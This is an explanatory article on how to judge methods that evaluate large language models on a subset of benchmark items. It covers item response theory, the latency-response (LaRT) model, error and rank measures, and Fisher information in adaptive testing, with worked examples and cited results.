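# Four criteria for judging LLM benchmarking methods: predictive power, item efficiency, validity across datasets and model efficiency

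## What a benchmarking method does, and the four criteria for judging it

A benchmark for large language models is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues for a model to fix. A benchmarking method turns a model's answers into a result, such as a percentage, an estimate of ability or a place in a ranking.

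The simplest way to benchmark a model is to give it every question in the test and report the share it answers correctly. Since 2024 researchers have published dozens of methods that use only a small part of the test and infer the results on the rest. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) judge such methods by four criteria: how well a method predicts unseen answers, how few questions it needs, how consistent its results are across datasets, and how few fully tested models it needs before it can work.

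### Why anyone wants to ask fewer questions

Benchmarking methods try to use fewer test items mainly because full evaluations are expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that running one model through HELM, a suite of 42 test scenarios that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees. For models that the testers ran themselves, it took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours. Agent benchmarks, where a model uses tools over many steps to complete each task, can cost far more per task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. One pass through GAIA, one of its benchmarks, can cost $2,829.

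*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at June 2026 prices, running one of three frontier models on SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935. Running one on the 517 tasks of SWE-bench Multimodal cost up to $2,270, or more than $4 a task. Developers pay again each time they change the model or the prompt. The Pythia project, an open study of how language models develop in training, released 154 snapshots of each of 16 models, so evaluating every snapshot takes 2,464 evaluations.

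According to Hugging Face, savings on ordinary question sets are 100 to 200 times, with the ranking of models nearly intact, but only 2 to 3.5 times at best on agent benchmarks. So the methods have been much less successful where each item is expensive to run.

Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, surveyed 119 papers on the subject and wrote down the aim that they share:

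L(partial result, full result) ≤ ε, while C(partial) < C(full)

Here L is the gap between the two results, ε is the largest acceptable gap, and C is cost. People agree on this formulation but disagree about which gap to measure (in scores, rankings or single answers) and which costs to count. A list of criteria is a way to settle those choices.

### The response matrix

Suppose we put the answers in a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Researchers call the table a response matrix and each question or task an item. In this invented example, 1 means right and 0 means wrong.

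| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| Model D | ? | 1 | ? | 0 | ? | ? |

Models A, B and C have answered every item. They are the source models, and a method learns from their rows. Model D is new. It is the target model, which we want to evaluate on only some of the items.

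Learning the properties of the items from the source models' answers is called calibration, and even this tiny matrix allows a little of it. Everyone got item 1 right, so it does nothing to separate these models. Items 2 and 3 have identical columns, so asking both looks like a waste. Item 4 picks out the strongest model. Item 5 is strange, because only the weakest model got it right. Real benchmarks have items like that too: Xu and colleagues found a small share of them in every dataset they used, and suggest wrong answer keys or faulty grading as the cause. (Three source models are of course far too few to condemn an item. With three rows, any pattern could be luck.)

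Every method then selects items for the target model and turns the answers into a score. Model D has answered items 2 and 4, getting one right and one wrong. The simplest scoring rule takes the average, which is 50%. Another rule looks for a source model with the same two answers, finds only model B, and fills in D's missing answers from B's row, which gives 60%. The two rules give scores ten points apart from the same answers, so it makes little sense to judge a choice of items without considering the scoring rule.

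In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) generalize this by dividing evaluation into selecting items, marking each answer, and combining the marks into one result. They observe that many studies take the marking as given and work on the other two steps. There are two main families of selection methods. Fixed-subset methods use a small set of items, chosen once and given to every target model. Adaptive testing chooses each next item based on how the model has done so far, as in some computer-based exams for people.

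### Item response theory

Copying the row of a look-alike is crude, and many methods use item response theory (IRT) instead. This is a family of statistical models from psychometrics, the science of measuring people's abilities with tests. The common two-parameter version gives the chance that a certain model answers a certain item correctly:

P(correct) = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

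θ is the model's ability, which nobody observes directly. The item has a difficulty b, on the same scale as ability, and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is exactly one half.

Suppose an item has discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0.2. For a model with ability θ = 1, a(θ − b) = 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the logistic function converts this to a probability of about 0.77 that the model answers correctly. For a weaker model with ability −0.5, the probability is about 0.26. If the discrimination were 0.5 instead, the probabilities would be 0.60 and 0.41, and a correct answer would be much weaker evidence about which of the two models gave it.

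Calibration here means estimating a and b for every item from the source models' rows. For a target model, the procedure holds a and b fixed and finds the θ that best explains the model's answers so far. It usually also uses a prior, an assumption that pulls the estimate towards the average model. Without one, a model that got its first three items right would have an infinite ability estimate. Given the estimated θ, the formula gives the probability of a correct answer on each item the model has not answered. Adding these probabilities to the number of items it has already answered correctly gives a predicted score for the whole test.

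Ability has no natural unit. A common convention sets its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 over the population of models, so an ability of 1 means one standard deviation above that population's average. A single number may also not be enough to describe a model's ability. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) give each model a general ability and several further abilities, and let each item depend on them in different proportions.

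### Static and active evaluation

Xu and colleagues distinguish two uses of IRT. In static evaluation, all the answers already exist. Someone fits the IRT model to the complete matrix, estimates each model's ability, and ranks the models. This saves no testing, but it can produce a better ranking than plain accuracy. Accuracy weights all items equally, while the two-parameter model weights each right answer in proportion to the item's discrimination, so two models that both score 60% can get different ability estimates.

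In active evaluation, the item parameters are already known, and the evaluator picks items for a new model. The savings come from this setting, which suits tight budgets and following a model through its training.

The word "static" causes some confusion because Hofmann and colleagues use it for any benchmark that gives all models the same items. They would call a fixed 100-item subset for new models static, whereas Xu and colleagues class the best-known work on fixed subsets as active evaluation.

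### The four criteria

Predictive power is a method's ability to predict a model's performance on unseen items from its answers to a limited set of items. Suppose model D has answered items 2 and 4, and the method gives it a 0.8 chance of getting item 3 right. If D then answers item 3 correctly, the prediction was off by 0.2. The average gap across many items and models is a measure of the method's predictive power.

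Item efficiency is how few items a method needs to estimate ability accurately. If one method needs 30 items to come close to the whole-test value for model D and another needs 90 to come equally close, the first is more item-efficient.

Xu and colleagues use "validity" to mean the consistency of model rankings across datasets. For example, a method with high validity would rank the same ten models in nearly the same order on two different algebra tests. The word usually has a stronger meaning. In psychometrics, validity concerns whether a test measures what people take it to measure, and two datasets could produce identical rankings while both measured the wrong thing.

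The last criterion is LLM efficiency, also called model efficiency, which is the number of models needed to estimate the item parameters accurately. If 40 source models give practically the same difficulties and discriminations as 100, the benchmark's owner could have skipped 60 full evaluations. The name is misleading because the criterion has nothing to do with how cheaply or quickly a language model runs. Each source model counts as one, whatever its size, speed or cost.

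Xu and colleagues assign predictive power and item efficiency to active evaluation, and validity and LLM efficiency to static evaluation. The last assignment is odd, because their definition of LLM efficiency refers to estimating the parameters "for active evaluation", and when they test it, they again justify its importance by its effect on the later evaluation of new models. They may have called it static because calibration uses complete rows, which resembles the static setting. But if all the answers already exist, using fewer source models saves nothing. The criterion makes most sense as a measure of the work needed to set up active evaluation.

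### Where the criteria come from, and what other lists contain

Xu and colleagues credit earlier work for most of this. Predictive power goes back to *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), which estimated a new model's score on a full benchmark from a small share of its items, using results from models that others had already run on every item. Polo, Weber and colleagues fitted their methods on one group of models and measured the error on a separate group, which is still the basic design. They predicted the overall score, while Xu and colleagues predict single answers, where errors are naturally larger.

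The main precedent for item efficiency and validity is Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive method by Hofmann and colleagues. Neither Hofmann's team nor Polo's lists LLM efficiency as a goal. Polo and colleagues could leave it out because, as they note, many models' answers to popular benchmarks are free to download. That is reasonable for an old and popular benchmark, but for a new one, or one with private questions, somebody has to pay for each model's answers. Xu and colleagues give this cost as their reason for counting how many models a method needs.

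Hofmann and colleagues judge methods by four dimensions of their own: efficiency, validity, variance and saturation. Efficiency again means using few items. Validity is close to Xu and colleagues' version: it is how well a result on one benchmark predicts a model's rank on another that targets the same capability. Variance is how much a model's measured performance changes between neighbouring snapshots of the same training run. Saturation occurs when models near the top of a benchmark and further improvement stops showing, and they measure it by how steadily the result rises during training. They chose these dimensions because they evaluated six models over the course of training, and a noisy or flat curve matters a great deal to someone monitoring a training run, though it may not to someone comparing finished models.

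The choice of criteria can change how a method is judged. Hofmann and colleagues found that the 100-item subsets from *tinyBenchmarks* did better than random items on validity but worse on variance. Xu and colleagues' list has no criterion for variance, so this weakness would not show up there. Both teams chose their criteria to test a method of their own, and both report that it came out ahead on all four. That is a reason to look at what the criteria leave out, though it doesn't make them bad.

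Counting items ignores how much each one costs to run. In the collection used by Krumdick and colleagues, an average item from one task, a puzzle about faulty tables, costs 60 times as much as a question on world religions from MMLU. They prefer to judge a method by how well it predicts performance on unseen tasks for a given number of tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text. Shi and colleagues built a system that stops an agent's run as soon as the outcome looks clear. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut 26% of all steps and changed the agents' measured success rates by 1.1 percentage points on average. Counting items would show no savings, because the system still starts every task.

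Ling and colleagues propose the broadest measure, which counts the resources a method uses over its whole life, including building the subset, updating it when models change, and waiting time. Waiting time matters particularly for adaptive tests, because each answer, or batch of answers, is needed to select the next questions.

### Latency-Response Theory and its data

Xu and colleagues apply their four criteria to Latency-Response Theory, or LaRT. LaRT starts from the idea that when a model reasons in writing before it answers, the length of that reasoning may carry information about the model's ability beyond whether the answer is right. Psychometricians have long used response times in a similar way with human test takers.

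LaRT has three parts. The first is an IRT model for correctness:

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + b)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one, and statisticians call this version a probit model. Ability θ and discrimination a mean the same as before, but b is now an intercept, so a larger b makes an item easier, and the difficulty is −b/a. An item with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0.2 would have b = −0.3.

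The second part describes the length T of the written reasoning, in tokens:

log T ~ Normal(ω − φτ, λ)

The logarithm of the length follows a normal distribution. ω is the item's baseline, which is higher for items that require more reasoning, and λ is the remaining variance. τ is the model's latent speed, an unobserved trait like ability, and φ is how strongly speed affects length on that item. Faster models write fewer tokens. With ω = 7 and φ = 0.5, a model of speed −1 would typically write about 1,800 tokens and a model of speed +1 about 670.

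The third part links the other two through a joint normal distribution of ability and speed, with correlation ρ, across the population of models. If ρ is zero, length carries no information about ability, and LaRT estimates ability just as ordinary IRT does. If ρ is strongly negative, able models tend to write more, so long reasoning raises a model's estimated ability. In Xu and colleagues' analysis for large numbers of items, the precision of the ability estimate is 1/(1 − ρ²) plus the information from the answers themselves. The first term is 1 when ρ = 0 and about 2.8 when ρ = −0.8. It does not grow with the number of items, so the advantage shrinks as tests get longer.

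The LaRT experiments used four sets of competition mathematics problems: MATH500 (500 items), AMC23 (40), AIME24 (30) and AIME25 (30). They covered over 80 open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with a limit of 10,240 tokens per answer. Each model answered with and without a worked example in the prompt, and each combination of model and prompt became a row in the matrix. Removing the rows with no right answers left 138, which are reported as 138 LLMs. Two rows from the same model are surely more alike than two rows from different models, yet LaRT treats all rows as independent, so the matrix holds less information than its size suggests. The models are also small, and AIME25 was too hard for most of them.

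On all four datasets the estimated ρ was strongly negative, and more so on the harder ones. The effect on rankings can be surprising. Among the models that Xu and colleagues ran on AIME25 without a worked example were three from the Qwen3 family:

| Model | Right answers (of 30) | Average reasoning length (tokens) | Order under IRT | Order under LaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 15 | 5,168 | 1 | 2 |
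| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 14 | 5,922 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | 3 | 3 |

The Instruct model overtakes the Thinking model despite getting one fewer answer right, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the Instruct model's longer reasoning. Length isn't the only factor, since Qwen3-32B wrote by far the most and stayed third of the three. Still, a developer whose model lost a place to a wordier one could fairly object that writing more doesn't make a model more capable. Xu and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some models reason at length on hard problems and still get them wrong, which may break the assumption that one ρ fits every model.

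## Predictive power: how well a method predicts answers it has not seen

Xu and colleagues measure how well a method predicts individual answers, while most other work on short tests tries to predict the score on the whole benchmark. A method can do well at one and badly at the other, so readers need to know which of the two an error figure describes.

### Errors on items and errors on scores

Take model D from the small response matrix above. It got item 2 right and item 4 wrong. Suppose a method now gives it a 0.9 chance on item 1, 0.8 on item 3 and 0.3 on item 5, and D then gets items 1 and 3 right and item 5 wrong. Write y for the actual answer (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and p for the predicted probability. The item-level mean absolute error, or MAE, is

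item-level MAE = average of |y − p| over unseen items = (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2

The same probabilities give the predicted score on all N items:

predicted score = (right answers so far + sum of p over unseen items) / N = (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 5 = 60%

total-score error = |actual score − predicted score| = |60% − 60%| = 0

Researchers then average either error over all target models. In this example, the same three predictions are off by 0.2 per item but give exactly the right score.

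Some methods don't predict answers to individual items. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, define the task as finding a function that turns the answers to the chosen items into a full-benchmark score. The simpler IRT estimator in *tinyBenchmarks* fits this definition, but it computes the score item by item, using probabilities in place of missing answers. The regression that Bowyer and colleagues recommend is fitted on the source models and predicts only the final score from the answers to the chosen items. It has a total-score error but no item-level error, so Xu and colleagues' measure doesn't apply to it.

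Krumdick and colleagues measure error by task, a level between single answers and the total score. They require methods to predict single answers, but they report the gap between predicted and actual accuracy on each task, averaged over tasks. A method that overrates a model in algebra and underrates it equally in history could still predict the total score perfectly, but its task-level error would show both mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that item-level measures may better capture how well a method predicts a model's behaviour, but they prefer the task level because it is easier to interpret and closer to how most people use benchmarks.

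### What rank correlation adds

Someone choosing between models may care only about their order. Suppose three models truly score 70%, 60% and 58%. A method that predicts 80%, 70% and 68% is ten points too high for every model but ranks them correctly. Another method predicts 70%, 58% and 60%. Its average error is only 1.3 points, but it swaps the last two models.

Two rank correlations are common. Kendall's τ looks at every pair of models and compares the number in the right order, C, with the number in the wrong order, W:

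τ = (C − W) / number of pairs

The second method orders two of three pairs correctly, so its τ is 1/3. As *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out, τ is just a rescaled share of correctly ordered pairs: if 80% of pairs are in the right order, τ is 0.6. Spearman's correlation uses d, the number of places by which each of n models is out of position:

Spearman = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For the second method this gives 0.5. Squaring d makes one large displacement count for more than several small ones.

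The two kinds of measure disagree in practice too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, compared several methods on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 6,511 reasoning items, with only ten source models. One was AnchorPoints, which groups items that the source models answered alike and asks one from each group. Another was GP-IRT, the combined estimator from *tinyBenchmarks*, which mixes IRT predictions with a weighted average of the answers to the chosen items. With 10 items per target model, the results were:

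| Method | Spearman correlation (higher is better) | Total-score MAE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.668 | 0.122 |
| AnchorPoints | 0.701 | 0.127 |
| GP-IRT | 0.681 | 0.093 |

AnchorPoints ranked the models best of these three and predicted their scores worst, slightly worse than random items did.

A rank correlation also depends on which models are in the pool. Models that score 20%, 50% and 80% are much easier to order than three that score within a point of each other. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables, derives how closely two independent benchmarks of the same size should agree. For large benchmarks, the remaining disagreement depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. So a correlation of 0.9 among very unequal models may be little evidence that a method can rank top models with similar scores.

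### The LaRT prediction experiment

Xu and colleagues tested predictive power at the item level, with ordinary IRT as the only rival. The procedure was as follows.

1. They pooled AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25 into one set of 100 items and dropped every row with no right answers. That left 128 rows, which they call LLMs, though again each row is a model combined with one of two prompts.
2. They picked 100 rows at random as source models and estimated the item parameters from them.
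3. They split the 100 items at random into five groups, or folds.
4. For each fold, they estimated the abilities of the 28 remaining rows from the other four folds, about 80 items, and predicted the answers in the fold they had left out.
5. They took the MAE between these probabilities and the actual answers.

LaRT uses the length of a model's reasoning only on the items used to estimate ability. It then predicts the result on a new item from ability and the item's parameters alone, as IRT does.

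| Fold left out | MAE, IRT | MAE, LaRT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.391 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.177 |
| 3 | 0.268 | 0.183 |
| 4 | 0.257 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.238 | 0.161 |
| Average | 0.269 | 0.183 |

LaRT's average error is about a third lower than IRT's, and its error is lower in all five folds. The margin ranges from 0.013 in fold 2 to 0.156 in fold 1, where IRT did very badly. Fold 1 alone does not explain the result, because without it the averages would still be 0.170 for LaRT and 0.238 for IRT. However, the five results are not independent, since the same 28 rows appear in every fold, the item parameters come from the same 100 source rows, and any two folds share most of the items used to estimate ability.

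The test is also easy. The definition of predictive power refers to a limited set of questions, but here the method sees about 80 answers to predict 20. Because the split was random, the target rows resemble the source rows, and some are probably the same model with the other prompt. Predicting the answers of models stronger than any source model is harder. LaRT and IRT faced the same conditions, so these conditions limit how far the result generalizes more than they bias the comparison.

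### Why absolute error rewards overconfidence

Xu and colleagues chose MAE because answers and predicted probabilities both lie between 0 and 1. That makes the subtraction possible, but it doesn't make the measure a good one. Suppose a model answers an item correctly with probability q, and a method predicts p. With probability q the answer is right and the error is 1 − p. Otherwise the error is p. The expected absolute error is therefore

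q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

This is a straight line in p. It slopes down when q is above one half, so the best prediction is 1, and slopes up when q is below one half, so the best prediction is 0. The true probability is therefore the best prediction only when it is 0, 1 or one half, and at one half every prediction does equally well.

For q = 0.7, the expected error is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is 0.42 if a method predicts the true probability (p = 0.7) and 0.30 if it predicts p = 1.

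Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can't expect to score better than by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, derive the same straight line and conclude that absolute error is not proper. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is always 0 or 1.

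Two common alternatives don't have the problem. Squared error, also known as the Brier score, has the expected value

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, and the first is zero only when p = q. Log loss charges −log p after a right answer and −log(1 − p) after a wrong one. Its expected value has the slope −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. Both are standard examples of strictly proper rules in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). For the item with q = 0.7, the expected errors are:

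| Prediction p | Absolute error | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Absolute error keeps falling until p = 1, while log loss and squared error are lowest at p = 0.7. Log loss grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so a single confident miss can ruin a method's average. Squared error penalizes such misses less.

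These objections to MAE don't apply to total scores. Predicting the median of the possible outcomes minimizes the expected absolute error. The median is a sensible prediction for a total score, but for a right-or-wrong answer it is just the more likely of the two outcomes.

Other work on item-level prediction uses different measures. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports Brier scores from a competition to predict AI systems' answers. Predicting one half for everything scores 0.250, which provides a baseline for interpreting other scores. An estimate that used a language model's prior knowledge scored 0.199 before it was given any answers, over 39 cases from seven hidden benchmarks.

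*Beyond Scores* (2026) uses AUC, the chance that an item the model got right had received a higher prediction than an item it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and the method averaged above 0.81 across 41 models when predicting answers within a single mathematics benchmark. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so overconfidence doesn't affect it. The task was harder than LaRT's in one respect, because the method had no difficulty or discrimination estimates for the unseen items and relied on labels of the abilities each item requires. In the LaRT experiment, the items were new to the target models, but the source models had already answered them.

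### What the LaRT result leaves open

LaRT's lower MAE could mean that its probabilities are better, more extreme, or both. The MAE comparison would be sound if both methods were well calibrated, meaning that models get about 70% of the items right where the prediction is 0.7, and likewise for every other value. For calibrated predictions, the expected absolute error is exactly twice the expected squared error, so both measures would rank the methods in the same order. No calibration check is reported for the experiment.

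Taken alone, even an MAE gap this large can favor the worse method. A method that always gave 0.73 to the outcome that then occurred would have an MAE of 0.27, about the same as IRT's. A second method that predicted only 0 or 1 and was wrong 18% of the time would have an MAE of 0.18, about the same as LaRT's. Yet the first method would give the right outcome the higher probability every time, and its squared error would be 0.07, against 0.18 for the second. Nothing suggests that IRT and LaRT behaved like this, but the MAE figures alone can't rule it out.

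The source of the gain is unclear. Reasoning length adds only a fixed amount to the precision of an ability estimate, about 1.8 if the correlation is −0.8. One item with discrimination 1 can add up to 0.64, so 80 items can easily add 20 or more for a model whose ability matches their difficulty. Length should therefore improve the ability estimate only slightly, which probably would not remove a third of the error by itself. LaRT may have estimated the item parameters better, as it did in Xu and colleagues' simulations. Its predictions may also be closer to 0 and 1.

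A trivial baseline, such as predicting failure on every item, would also help. These problems are hard for small models, and the baseline's MAE would equal the models' average accuracy. If the 28 rows averaged 25% correct answers, its MAE would be 0.25, lower than IRT's 0.269.

The result is decent evidence that, on this kind of data, LaRT's predictions are closer to the answers than IRT's in absolute terms, but it doesn't establish that LaRT's probabilities are more trustworthy. Xu and colleagues published their code and data, so anyone can compute squared error and log loss for the same predictions.

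### How errors on single items cancel in a total

Suppose a model gets six of ten unseen items right. A flat method predicts 0.6 for every item. A sharp method predicts 1 for the six right answers, 1 for one of the wrong ones, and 0 for the other three. We round each method's probabilities to right or wrong. Its agreement is the share of items where the rounded prediction matches the model's actual result.

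| Method | Predicted score | Total-score error | Item-level MAE | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% | 0 points | 0.48 | 60% |
| Sharp | 70% | 10 points | 0.10 | 90% |

The flat method does not identify which items the model will fail, but it predicts the total more accurately than the sharp method. Its predictions are 0.4 too low on six items and 0.6 too high on four, so its errors sum to zero. The sharp method makes one mistake, which no other error offsets.

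The total-score error can never exceed the item-level MAE, because item errors with opposite signs cancel in the total but not in the MAE. Accurate item predictions therefore guarantee an accurate total, but the total can also be accurate when the item predictions are poor.

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they compared GP-IRT with their own method, RepCore, which uses the source models' internal activations to help choose items. They took the agreement measure from Vivek and colleagues' *Anchor Points* (2023), where thirty items were enough to reproduce the model Falcon-7B's predictions on a sentiment test with 92% agreement. On BBH with 20 items, GP-IRT and RepCore had nearly the same total-score MAE, but GP-IRT's agreement was 8.3 points lower (Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as about 9). Similar gaps appeared on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on SEED-Bench-2-Plus,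 which tests models on images containing text.

| Benchmark and number of items | MAE, GP-IRT | MAE, RepCore | Agreement, GP-IRT | Agreement, RepCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, 20 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 63.1% | 71.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, 20 | 0.065 | 0.067 | 65.1% | 74.4% |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus, 50 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 74.9% | 79.7% |

GP-IRT has slightly lower MAE in all three rows but clearly worse agreement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a method can lower its MAE by pulling predictions towards the overall average, or through errors that cancel out. They warn against relying on MAE alone.

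That warning matters less to someone who only wants the score. Item-level errors partly cancel in an average, and much of this cancellation is harmless. Suppose a method correctly assigns a model a 0.7 chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly, and the answers are independent. Its item-level MAE is 0.42, which looks poor, but the standard deviation of its total-score error is only about 1.4 percentage points. Errors that share a sign don't cancel, such as those from overestimating the model's ability, which raises every prediction. A developer who wants to know which problems a model will fail needs the item-level figures.

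Because agreement rounds each prediction, it treats predictions on the same side of the threshold, such as 0.51 and 0.99, as the same. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes the underlying measure, the share of rounded predictions that are wrong, as proper but not strictly proper for this reason. Agreement also needs a baseline, because if a model gets 90% of a benchmark right, a method that predicts success on every item reaches 90% agreement without having learned anything about the items.

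## Item efficiency: how many questions a test needs

The simplest short test is a random sample of the benchmark's items, and any cleverer method has to beat it. If a model would get a share p of all items right, its score on a random sample of n items has the standard error

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on a sample of items and its true score. For a model with a true score of 70%, a sample of 100 items has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such samples give a score within two standard errors of the true one, or between 61% and 79%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, and reducing it to one point takes 2,100 items.

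*Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) applies the formula to samples of 10 to 500 items per language and reports that accuracy begins to stabilize between 250 and 500. The standard error is largest when a model gets half the items right, at 3.2 points with 250 items and 2.2 points with 500.

The size of the error also depends on which set of questions the sample represents. If only the score on this benchmark matters, the error shrinks to zero as the model answers all the items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) instead treats the benchmark's own questions as random draws from a larger, unseen population, so even a complete run has a standard error. On the 30 problems of AIME25, that standard error is 9.1 points for a model that gets half of them right. The two Qwen3 models that solved 15 and 14 problems differ by only 3.3 points, so we can't tell from accuracy alone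 which is better.

The formula also assumes that questions are independent. When questions come in related groups, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* finds that the correct standard error can be over three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Tripling the standard error reduces precision as much as removing eight of every nine independent questions.

### Fisher information

Random sampling treats all items as interchangeable. IRT weights each item separately, and Fisher information measures how much one answer should narrow the estimate of ability.

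In the two-parameter model, the ability estimate is the θ that makes the observed answers most likely. An answer y (1 for right, 0 for wrong) adds y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) to the log-likelihood, where P is the chance of a right answer. As θ changes, this contribution changes at the rate a(y − P). If that slope is nearly always close to zero, the answer hardly moves the estimate. Fisher information is the variance of the slope. A right-or-wrong answer has variance P(1 − P), so

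information = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information, a²P(1 − P), is largest when P is one half, which happens when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty. The information is then a²/4. It is close to zero when the model is almost certain to answer correctly or almost certain to answer incorrectly.

IRT assumes that a model's answers are independent once we fix its ability. The log-likelihoods of independent answers add up, and so do the variances of their slopes. The information in a test is therefore the sum over its items, and

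standard error of ability = 1 / √(total information)

A test needs a total information of 1/0.3², or 11.1, to get the standard error down to 0.3. An item with discrimination 1.5 provides 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.56 if its difficulty matches the model's ability, so about 20 such items are enough. If the items are 2 units too easy, the model gets 95% of them right and each provides only 0.10, so the test needs about 110. Items that are 2 units too hard also provide only 0.10 each.

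| Distance between ability and difficulty | Chance of a right answer (easier item) | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.563 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.336 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.102 | 110 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.024 | 455 |

Discrimination matters even more, because the formula squares it. Halving a from 1.5 to 0.75 raises the number of matched items a test needs from 20 to about 80. But a highly discriminating item is informative only over a narrow range of ability. An item with a = 3 provides 2.25 units of information about a perfectly matched model but only 0.02 about a model 2 units away, less than an item with a = 1.5 provides at that distance. A small set of items can therefore be excellent for one model and nearly useless for another, which is the argument for adaptive tests.

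IRT does not reduce the number of items a test needs if all the items are alike. Twenty identical items with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty matched to the model's ability give a standard error of 0.3 in ability. That corresponds to about 11 percentage points of accuracy on those items, the same as the random-sample formula gives for 20 items at p = 0.5. IRT reduces the number by using differences between items that are known in advance.

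A real test allows a rough check of the arithmetic. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models adaptively on a bank of 2,815 medical questions and stopped each test at a standard error of 0.3. The average discrimination in the bank was 1.01, so a matched item provides about 0.26 units of information and the formula gives 44 items. The estimates also used a prior with a standard deviation of 1, which adds 1 to the precision (one over the squared standard error) and lowers the number to 40. The tests used 1.3% of the bank, or about 37 items. The small difference is probably because the procedure tends to choose items with above-average discrimination.

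Zheng and colleagues also convert standard errors into reliability, a more familiar quantity in psychometrics:

reliability = 1 − (standard error)²

Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated abilities that reflects real differences between models. When abilities have a standard deviation of 1, a standard error of 0.3 gives a reliability of 0.91. Raising reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 takes twice the information, and so about twice as many items of the same quality.

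### The LaRT experiment and its moving target

Xu and colleagues tested item efficiency with an adaptive procedure. Each model started with ten items, and the procedure then repeatedly added the remaining item that was most informative at the model's current ability estimate. They measured the distance between this estimate and the same method's estimate from all the items. They compared abilities instead of rankings because a tiny change in ability can move a model many places in a ranking.

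The LaRT paper reports that LaRT gets close to the estimate it makes from all items with fewer items than ordinary IRT needs. The paper shows this in a graph but doesn't state how many items LaRT saves.

This measure compares LaRT and IRT each with its own final estimate, so a method can do well on it even if its estimates are inaccurate. For example, a method that gave every model an ability of zero would converge immediately. Or suppose a model's true ability is 1.0. One method estimates 0.8 after 20 items and 1.0 after all of them, while another estimates 0.45 after 20 items and 0.5 after all of them. The second method looks four times as good because its 20-item estimate is 0.05 from its final estimate, compared with 0.2 for the first, but that 20-item estimate is 0.55 below the model's true ability.

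The choice of target makes a difference in practice too. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built an adaptive system called ATLAS and measured its error in two ways. One target was the ability that their IRT model estimates from the whole bank. The other was the plain percentage of right answers, which doesn't depend on any IRT model. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, they compared ATLAS with 100 random items:

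| Method | Items | Average error in ability | Average error in percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 100 | 0.103 | 2.1 points |
| ATLAS | 48 | 0.064 | 2.3 points |

ATLAS has a much smaller error in ability but a slightly larger error in percent correct. Because it used half as many items, it did well on both measures, but someone who saw only the ability column would overrate it.

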